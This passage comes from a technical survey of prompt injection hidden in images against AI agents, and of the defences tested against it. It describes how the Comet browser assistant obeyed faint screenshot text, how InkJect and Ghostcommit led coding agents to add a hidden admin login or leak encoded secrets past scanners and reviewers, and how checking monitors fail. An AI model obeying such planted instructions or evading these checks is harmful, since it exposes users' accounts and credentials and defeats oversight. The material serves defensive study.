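The attack was much weaker without the open captioner, because it had to transfer from CLIP models. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, 38% of them were false and the attack succeeded in 19% of tasks. With no captions, it succeeded in 10%. By comparison, an attacker who could add ordinary text to the listing succeeded in 40% of tasks with GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of 67% applies to an older model and an agent with an open component, so it is weak evidence of how well a commercial model resists altered pixels.

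The attack also worked more often when the picture filled more of the screenshot. In a simplified test where text beside the picture described the real product, the CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time with a picture 128 pixels across in a screenshot 2,048 pixels across, and 38% of the time with a picture 256 pixels across in a screenshot 512 pixels across. Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be more exposed than websites because they show fewer and larger pictures.

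They also tested agents that check their own work. In one design, an evaluator model reviews what the agent has done and can make it try again. The table shows the results for this design and for another that scores several possible actions before choosing one.

| Agent with GPT-4o and an open captioner | ASR if the checking model sees a true caption | ASR if it also sees the false caption |
|---|---|---|
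| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| With scored actions | 26% | 38% |

Without checking, the rate was 31%. A second model therefore helped only when it had information the attacker had not corrupted. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

All these figures apply only when the agent reaches the altered picture. Wu and colleagues started each attack on the page where the picture appeared, and used only tasks that an agent could complete when it was not under attack. On a real site, an agent may never open the attacker's listing.

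Later research improved the weakest part of the attack, its transfer to commercial models. On GPT-4o, CoTTA far outperformed a method that Ding and colleagues call Agent-Attack, although the comparison measured answers, not actions. Agent-Attack is probably Wu's method, whose code is published under the name agent-attack. Other teams looked for new ways to reach the agent, such as *AdInject* (2025), which delivers the attack through advertisements.

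### Faint text in a browser screenshot

Browsers with built-in AI agents reached the public in 2025. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, an October 2025 post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, describes an attack on one of them, Perplexity's Comet. Comet's assistant lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Brave's researchers put instructions into an image on a page, in faint light blue letters on yellow. Thin letters that differ from their background mainly in blue are hard for people to read. When a user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant treated the words as commands and used its browser tools to carry them out.

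Chaikin and Sahib could not tell how Comet read the letters, because its code is not public. They thought it might use OCR and pass the result to the language model as text. The danger to the user is the same either way, but if Comet did use OCR, the demonstration shows only that an OCR program can read faint letters and that the language model then followed them, not that a vision encoder detected them.

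This is dangerous because of what the assistant can access. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading data on another. An assistant acting for a logged-in user can get around this policy by opening the second site itself. A hidden command on a forum page might therefore lead the assistant into the user's email or bank account.

In its post, Brave demonstrated the flaw but gave no success rate and did not name the language model Comet was using. Brave competes with Perplexity and was preparing its own browser agent. It reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. In the post, Brave did not mention a reply from Perplexity or say whether the company had fixed the flaw.

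More is known about Perplexity's response to an earlier flaw in Comet, which Brave reported in July 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed text from web pages to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. According to Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*, Perplexity released a patch within days, but further testing showed that it was incomplete.

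The October post also covers Fellou, another browser with an AI assistant. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones if the user simply asked it to open the attacker's page. This attack is one of a wider group of prompt injections whose text is neither hidden nor in an image. Brave reported the flaw to the company two months before publication, and again the post mentions no reply. At Opera's request, Brave delayed publishing details of an injection flaw in the Opera Neon browser. Chaikin and Sahib trace all these flaws to software that mixes trusted requests with untrusted content and then lets the model act on the result.

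### Instructions in code repositories

A coding agent may open pictures in a software project because they contain diagrams or designs. DeepKeep (2026) announced an attack called InkJect that exploits this. The attacker puts a picture with hidden instructions in a public repository, an online store of a project's files. When a developer later asks a model to build something using that repository as a reference, the model reads the picture as part of the task.

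In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page on a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials that would have let the attacker into the site, and it did not tell the developer. A developer who read the new code might well have noticed the login system, since it takes a lot of code, but people who delegate such work do not always read the result.

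DeepKeep names four models as susceptible: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. It says success varied between them, but its press release gives no success rates, number of trials or details of the method. DeepKeep says it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the release quotes no response from either. The company sells products that protect AI systems, including an "AI Firewall" and automated attack testing, so it benefits if people think existing protection is inadequate.

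The release describes two ways of evading security scans. The first is to skew the lettering or distort its perspective, which defeated OCR scanners but left the text readable to the models. This fits the wide gap Tang and Shin found between OCR programs and VLMs on poor-quality footage. The second is to put white text on a white background. If the image was an ordinary picture, the text must have been slightly off-white. The image may instead have been in a format such as SVG, which can store words as characters with a colour attached. An agent that opened such a file as text would read the words whatever their colour.

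Yossi Altevet, DeepKeep's technology chief, says that models obeyed instructions in images that they would have refused as text. But in the Cisco experiments, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with fewer harmful requests as images than as text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning the text an agent receives from its tools into pictures as a defence, because models trained to follow instructions tend to follow them less as pictures. The same study found that harmless training on instructions in pictures weakened this protection. Altevet may be right about the attacks his company tried, but without published rates nobody can tell how widely his claim applies.

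Ten days after DeepKeep's announcement, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City published an attack called Ghostcommit. The security company NSFOCUS divides the attack into two stages in its account of their study, *AI Security Incident Case*.

In the first, the attacker submits a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that adds a PNG image and a text file called AGENTS.md, where projects keep conventions for coding agents. The text file refers to the image, which contains the harmful instruction. Human reviewers see only that someone has added a binary file, and seldom open it. AI review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default.

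The second stage begins when a developer asks a coding agent to write routine code. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the picture and follows the instructions in it. It copies the project's passwords and access keys into the new code as a list of numbers, one for each character. Programs that search code for leaked secrets do not recognise them in that form. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can turn the numbers back into text.

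This attack hides the instruction in an image file that neither people nor the review tools open, so bold black lettering on white would work as well as faint lettering. It also relies on ordinary text, because AGENTS.md directs the agent to the image. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026) describes the AI code reviewer as leaking the secrets, but in NSFOCUS's account the reviewer only fails to notice the image, and a different agent leaks the secrets later.

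Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public repositories over 90 days to find out whether such a change could get into a project. Of those accepted, 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a program. A stranger would probably find it harder to get a change accepted without review than this figure suggests, because many pull requests come from a project's regular developers, whose work others may accept on trust.

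### The model and the software around it

According to NSFOCUS, the success of Ghostcommit depended almost entirely on the coding tool rather than the model. Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the secrets with several models. Anthropic's Claude Code refused even with a model that had followed the instructions in the other tools.

This is possible because a coding tool does much more than pass the user's request to the model. It also supplies standing instructions, decides which files the model may open, and may require approval before certain actions. Developers call this surrounding software the harness. When Trail of Bits used a resized image to leak calendar data, the attack likewise depended on a setting that approved every action automatically.

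*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the effect of the harness directly, though with written instructions instead of images. The same Claude Opus model received an identical repository containing malicious setup instructions in Claude Code and in GitHub's Copilot CLI. It detected the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001).

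Claude Code had an advantage against Ghostcommit because it made the model stop and check before running anything. Copilot CLI did better against a variant that used an external web address, thanks to standing instructions that emphasised security. Claude Code's refusal to carry out Ghostcommit therefore does not prove that it is safer in general.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model, even when the surrounding software stays the same. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools to test several models on hidden text that the study had found in GitHub projects. GPT-5.6 Luna followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a favourable verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. The stronger models refused or pointed out the injection. A success rate is therefore incomplete without the names of both the model and the tool.

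### Has anyone used hidden image instructions maliciously?

Researchers or security companies staged all of these image-based attacks. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) calls Ghostcommit a proof of concept. OffSeq's security listing *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* rates the screenshot flaw in Comet as medium severity and reports no known exploits in the wild.

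An absence of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A victim would see an odd answer or an unexpected action by their assistant, and would have little reason to suspect an image. Even an investigator who did suspect one would need the original file, since a copy that was resized or saved as a compressed JPEG may no longer contain the instruction.

There is firmer evidence for attacks that use hidden text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found attacks in real GitHub projects, inside HTML comments, which a web page does not display. When the researchers removed the comments, no model followed the attacks. Removing comments would not stop an instruction hidden in a PNG image.

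White text in a document belongs with these comments rather than with faint lettering, though the two look alike to a reader. A web page, word-processor file or typical PDF stores words as characters and their colour as separate formatting. Software that extracts the words for a model usually discards the colour, so white text on a white page arrives as clearly as black, and the model needs no vision to read it. In a screenshot of the same page, the white text disappears unless its colour differs slightly from the background. A report of hidden white text in a CV or on a website is therefore evidence of an attack through an image only if it also shows that the model received the page as a picture.

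Counting hidden instructions in pictures would be harder than searching files for comments. Researchers would have to open each picture, increase its contrast, shrink it as common services do, and look for words in every version. This could find faint lettering and resizing attacks. An optimised perturbation contains no words, so they would also have to ask several models about the picture before and after slight blurring or compression, and look for suspicious changes in the answers.

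## Which defences work, and against which kind of hidden instruction?

A service can run similar checks on every picture before passing it to the model. It can also alter the picture, train the model to resist hidden instructions, or restrict what the model can do if an attack succeeds. Most published tests of these defences cover only one kind of attack, usually an optimised perturbation or plain black text on white. Few include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

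### Altering the image

An optimised perturbation depends on the combined effect of many small changes, so disturbing them slightly may break it. Zhang and colleagues tested three defences of this kind on MiniGPT-4, using images that set the tone of its answers. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each colour value. DiffPure adds noise and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. The table shows the percentage of answers with the intended tone.

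| Image and defence | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 18 | 16 | 66 |
| Altered image, no defence | 44 | 33 | 70 |
| Altered image, JPEG | 23 | 10 | 63 |
| Altered image, Gaussian noise | 66 | 32 | 64 |
| Altered image, DiffPure | 23 | 11 | 72 |
| Visible patch, no defence | 54 | 33 | 67 |
| Visible patch, JPEG | 52 | 26 | 70 |
| Visible patch, Gaussian noise | 55 | 32 | 69 |
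| Visible patch, DiffPure | 25 | 18 | 68 |

JPEG compression and DiffPure both cut positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% rate without an attack. The neutral column is less informative because most answers were neutral even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues write that all three defences block the original attack, but their figures for Gaussian noise contradict this. With noise, positive answers rose from 44% to 66%, and negative answers hardly changed. The 66% could be a misprint, but that would not explain why the negative answers hardly changed.

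Zhang and colleagues used the visible patches, made with a method by Bailey and colleagues, as an example of an adaptive attack. Under JPEG compression, the patches still produced positive answers 52% of the time. A viewer would notice them, so the test doesn't show that an inconspicuous perturbation can survive compression. An attacker could try to make one that does by simulating the compression at every step of the optimisation, which favours changes that survive it. Zhang and colleagues leave the design of such an attack to future work.

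DiffPure works only on pictures like those its image-generating model was trained on, so a version made for photographs might need retraining for medical scans or stock charts.

### Why faint lettering may survive

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for finer patterns. In a plain grey block at a common medium quality setting, a thick letter that raises the whole block by 6 levels survives the rounding, but the rounding completely removes a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by the same amount.

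Broad, faint letters should therefore withstand compression better than a fine perturbation, although thin strokes may blur. Weak random noise should not erase the letters either, because it largely averages out. Zhang's tests cannot confirm this because MiniGPT-4 was too poor at reading.

Stronger treatment can stop instructions written as lettering, but it also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attached a block of black text on white to the side of each picture, telling the model to print random strings instead of answering the user's question. Noise reduced the attack's success rate from 25.1% to 7.6% and accuracy on clean pictures from 49.6% to 46.8%. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a different model on the same benchmark and found that noise stopped the attack entirely but reduced accuracy on clean pictures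 from 51.7% to 39.1%.

Lu and colleagues also had an image-editing model remove the injected text. No attack succeeded, and accuracy on attacked pictures was 48.5%, almost as high as on clean ones. But the editing took about 13 seconds per picture, and the text was easy to find. The editing model would have to detect faint lettering before it could remove it.

### Scanning for text

A service can search for faint lettering with OCR, preferably after increasing the contrast. An example in *Thyme* (2025) shows a model writing code to double a picture's contrast, which made the faint word "communities" much easier to read. Doubling the contrast moves every colour value *v* twice as far from the picture's average brightness *m*:

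*v*′ = *m* + 2(*v* − *m*)

Doubling an image's contrast turns a difference of 8 levels into 16, but it can also erase text because no value can exceed 255. In a picture with an average value of 150, 248 and 255 both become 255, so off-white letters on a white wall disappear. Stretching each small area separately, so that its darkest value becomes 0 and its lightest 255, is safer. This makes faint letters on a plain background obvious, though it also exaggerates texture.

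Many harmless pictures contain text, so finding text in an image is weak evidence of a hidden instruction. Text that appears only after strong enhancement is more suspicious, because people who put text in a picture usually want it to be read. There seems to be no published test of how many hidden instructions a scan for such text would catch.

The scanner must also read everything the target model can read, and OCR programs often cannot, as with the skewed lettering in DeepKeep's InkJect. A VLM can read more, but it also misses text. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) collected 1,076 pictures from real content moderation, with web domains, contact details and slogans built into their coarse structure. In the published examples, GPT, Gemini and Claude all reported no text where people could read some. Shrinking the pictures only partly fixed this. A VLM used as a scanner could also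 follow the hidden instruction, such as one to report that the picture contains no text.

### Comparing the image with altered copies

Scanning for text cannot find an optimised perturbation. Detectors can instead look for unstable behaviour. If *f* is the vision encoder and T a harmless edit such as compression, blurring or mirroring, the detector computes

cos( *f*(*x*), *f*(T(*x*)) )

A clean picture and its edited copy should have similar vectors. If the picture contains a perturbation and the edit disrupts it, the vectors should differ more. Zhang and colleagues measured the average similarity over six kinds of edit.

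| Model | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.860 | 0.605 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.496 | 0.310 |
| LLaVA | 0.452 | 0.396 |

The two ranges overlap heavily on LLaVA, with standard deviations of 0.174 and 0.153. If the values follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the averages would flag about 57% of perturbed images and 44% of clean ones, which is little better than guessing.

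On MiniGPT-4, comparing each image only with a JPEG copy separates clean images (0.880) from perturbed ones (0.555) more clearly. Under the same assumption, a threshold of 0.75 would catch about 96% of perturbed images and wrongly flag about 5% of clean ones. Even that could be impractical, because if 100 of 100,000 uploaded pictures were perturbed, the detector would catch about 96 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

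*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reduces the computation this approach needs by checking images in stages. It first compares each image with transformed copies, a quick test that clears most clean images. For the rest, it compares text embeddings, and it uses a powerful language model only when it needs to reconcile conflicting answers.

Other detectors examine how the model interprets an image. *MirrorCheck* (2024) feeds the model's description of an image to an image generator, then compares the generated image with the original. This can expose an attack that makes a model describe a dog as a sheep. It would probably miss an attack that makes the model read a stock chart optimistically, or the delayed attack by Schlarmann and Hein, in which the model's first answer is normal.

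Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, look for a single direction in the model's hidden states that separates adversarial images from harmless ones. They used images that provoke harmful responses, so the direction may not detect a hidden instruction whose output looks innocent. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with many general prompts and examine the pattern of responses. They also tested their detector against attacks designed with knowledge of it, which Zhang and colleagues did not do for their similarity check.

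Faint lettering should be harder for similarity checks to catch, because compression or slight blurring usually leaves the letters in both the original and the altered image. Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard instead uses changes of size to detect lettering that appears when the image is shrunk.

### Training a more robust vision encoder

Developers can also train the vision encoder to ignore small changes. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that its vectors stay close to those the original encoder produces for clean images. The training minimises the average of

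max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*) ‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. At each step, a program looks for the change δ that disturbs the vector most, and the training then reduces its effect. Because the vectors stay similar, the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without any retraining of the language model. The study trained encoders with budgets of 2 and 4, and only the version with a budget of 4 fully withstood targeted attacks with imperceptible changes.

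This protection reduces accuracy. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained encoders in LLaVA-1.5. The table gives average image-captioning scores, where higher is better.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack with ε = 4 | Attack with ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 |

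The robust encoder lost about 13% of its score on clean images. Under attack, it kept far more of its performance than the standard encoder, but its descriptions were still much worse than usual. These scores measure caption quality, not how often an attacker's chosen sentence appears. The attack budgets were also well below the 16 used by Ding and colleagues and the 32 used by Zhang and colleagues.

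Researchers have tried to make models robust with less loss of accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that short adversarial fine-tuning greatly worsened CLIP's results on clean images, and instead trained the encoder on adversarial images from the start. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes a lighter adjustment called R-Adapt and reports a better balance between robustness and accuracy, including on LLaVA. However, Zhang and colleagues observe that little of this work has reached production models, and suggest that the loss of accuracy is one reason.

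The formula covers every change within the budget, including changes shaped like letters, so an encoder that fully met the goal at a budget of 4 would ignore lettering that differs from its background by up to 4 levels. Zhu's faintest lettering differed by 8 levels, which is outside that budget. Raising the budget to 16 or 32 might suppress such text, but it would also make the model worse at reading pale print the user wants read.

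### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers can train models to give the user's request priority over anything in a picture, and current models already do this to some extent. *Render Before Reading* gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image, such as "answer in French" and "answer in German". Given only one of the instructions, each model nearly always followed it. Given both, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text.

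That preference alone is not a reliable defence. Another test in the study used images of documents containing injected commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro still made an unauthorised tool call in 55% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 64%, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. These attacks used fixed templates. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was also 0% with the templates, but it rose to 17.8% under adaptive attacks.

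Lu and colleagues trained a model on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that served the user over the one that served the attacker. This cut the attack success rate from 25.1% to 2.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 49.6% to 40.7%. Simply telling the model to ignore instructions in the image raised the attack success rate to 31.5%. They suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the injected text.

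### ARGUS

ARGUS, Lu and colleagues' own defence, changes the model's internal calculations while it writes an answer. The researchers gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures with injected text and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network, for two continuations. One answered the user and the other obeyed the attacker. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart:

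P(following the attacker) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the vector of activations, *w* and *b* are learned values, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probes were almost 100% accurate at most layers. The vector *w* points towards following the attacker, so moving the activations the other way favours the user:

*a*′ = *a* − α*w*, where α = max(0, (*w* · *a* + *b* + τ) / ‖*w*‖²)

The formula makes the smallest move that takes the activations a set distance, τ, onto the user's side of the boundary. If they are already there, α is 0 and they don't move.

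Moving too far makes the answers worse, and so do some directions. Lu and colleagues found several directions that separated the two behaviours, then searched for the combination that best preserved correct answers. The complete system has three stages:

- **Detection:** a probe in the early layers checks for an injected instruction, so that clean pictures normally go through unchanged.
- **Steering:** the system adjusts activations in the middle layers as the model generates each token. It uses a fixed strength for the first token and the formula for the rest.
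- **Filtering:** a probe in the late layers checks the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

On images, the ARGUS defence reduced attack success from 25.1% to 0.1% and left accuracy on clean images at 49.6%. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 30.9% to 46.3%. The defence added 3 milliseconds of processing per image. Without its final filter, 4.3% of attacks succeeded.

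Hong and colleagues, a different team at the same university as ARGUS's lead authors, later compared ARGUS with four training methods, including their own, ERASE. The table shows their results for pictures on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 46.6% | 8.3% |
| ARGUS | 59.2% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 51.0% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
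| GRPO | 58.4% | 49.5% | 9.3% |
| SecOPD | 58.4% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| ERASE | 59.2% | 59.7% | 0.0% |

GRPO, which trains a model by rewarding whole answers, did not reduce the attack's success. ERASE trains a model to ignore the injected text and still use the rest of the picture. A frozen copy of the original model receives the picture with the text blanked out, while the model being trained receives the full picture. Training then moves that model's probabilities for each token towards those of the frozen copy.

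ARGUS did much worse outside this benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without pictures, the version trained on images rejected 82.9% of a smaller model's answers, although it had not detected an injection. Its final filter had misclassified ordinary answers as successful attacks, and accuracy fell from 75% to 14%. ERASE kept accuracy at 77%.

Neither study tested an adaptive attack, and both used the same kind of large, legible text. The attack in Hong's test also worked only 8.3% of the time with no defence, so it was a weak test. Faint lettering might produce similar activations once a model has read it, in which case these defences could help. It is harder to predict whether they would work against an optimised perturbation, because someone with the model's weights could compute one that produces the attacker's answer while keeping the probe readings on the user's side.

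### Limiting what an injected model can do

Restrictions on an agent's actions apply however the instruction reached the model. Tenten, a developer site, recommends read-only access by default, with separate permission to write, delete or send messages. It also recommends passwords and access keys that expire quickly, and human approval for actions that cannot be undone. The request for approval should show the target, scope and expected effect. Trail of Bits' theft of calendar data relied on a configuration that skipped human approval. Approval protects less when an agent asks so often that people stop reading the requests.

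Developers can also keep untrusted pictures away from the model that controls the tools. For example, a model with no tools could read a receipt and pass only the date and amount, in a fixed format, to a second model that files expenses. A hidden command to send an email would not fit the format, so it could not reach the second model. *Render Before Reading* notes that controls of this general type can give stronger and sometimes provable guarantees, but take considerable work to build.

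However, a hidden instruction could still make the first model report the wrong amount, miss a tumour or give a slanted reading of a stock chart. Separation would not prevent these harms, because they come from the false answer itself. Separation is also difficult when the user wants a free-form description of a picture, because there is no fixed format for software to check.

### What AI companies report

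AI companies publish safety test results for their models in documents called system cards. Recent cards include results for prompt injection against agents that use browsers or operate a computer through its screen. The table lists results from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Setting | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
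| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents reading outside material | Automated attacker | 3.77% |

Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 results separately from its system cards. Its adaptive attacker tries and combines techniques already known to work. One of those system cards also lists tests with adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browser use.

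VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, reported that the attack success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts. The observed rate was lower even after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

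The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but a true success rate of up to about 2% could produce it by chance. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other area of agent safety.

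OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find successful prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that its attacks succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models when the instruction came from outside material, such as a web page or an uploaded file. When GPT-Red wrote directly to GPT-5.6 Sol, its attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

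Gray Swan's newer tests show large differences between developers' models. The chance of a successful injection across 15 attacks was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

None of these rates is specific to instructions hidden in images. Tests of computer use are the most relevant, because an agent that works from screenshots receives text as pixels, but they do not measure how a model handles faint lettering or optimised pixels. Chen and colleagues' attack with full-contrast text succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in 47% of cases, far above most of the companies' figures. The tasks and safeguards differed, but a low rate in a system card does not rule out a stronger attack through an image. A model may also resist an attack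 for reasons other than a deliberate defence, as Claude 4.5 probably did with CoTTA.

### Defences and kinds of attack

In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies described above measured that combination.

| Defence | Faint lettering | Optimised perturbation | Pattern revealed by resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Untested; broad letters probably survive | Stopped the original attack on MiniGPT-4, but not visible patches | Untested |
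| DiffPure | Untested | Stopped the original attack and greatly weakened visible patches | Untested |
| Gaussian noise | Untested; strong noise stopped plain text but reduced accuracy | Failed against positive and negative tone on MiniGPT-4 | Untested |
| OCR with higher contrast | Untested | Cannot work, as there is no text to find | Untested; must scan the smaller copy |
| Comparison with altered copies | Untested | Worked fairly well on MiniGPT-4, poorly on LLaVA | ScaleGuard reduced success but did not stop it |
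| Repairing the picture before shrinking it | Untested | Untested | Worked for image classifiers; untested for written instructions |
| Robust vision encoder | Untested | Helped at budgets of 4 and 8; reduced accuracy on clean images | Untested |
| Training to put the user first | Untested; most methods worked on plain text | Untested | Untested |
| ARGUS | Untested; worked on plain text, but refused many harmless answers elsewhere | Untested | Untested |
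| Restricted permissions and separation | Untested; should limit actions but not false answers | Untested; same expected limits | Untested; same expected limits |
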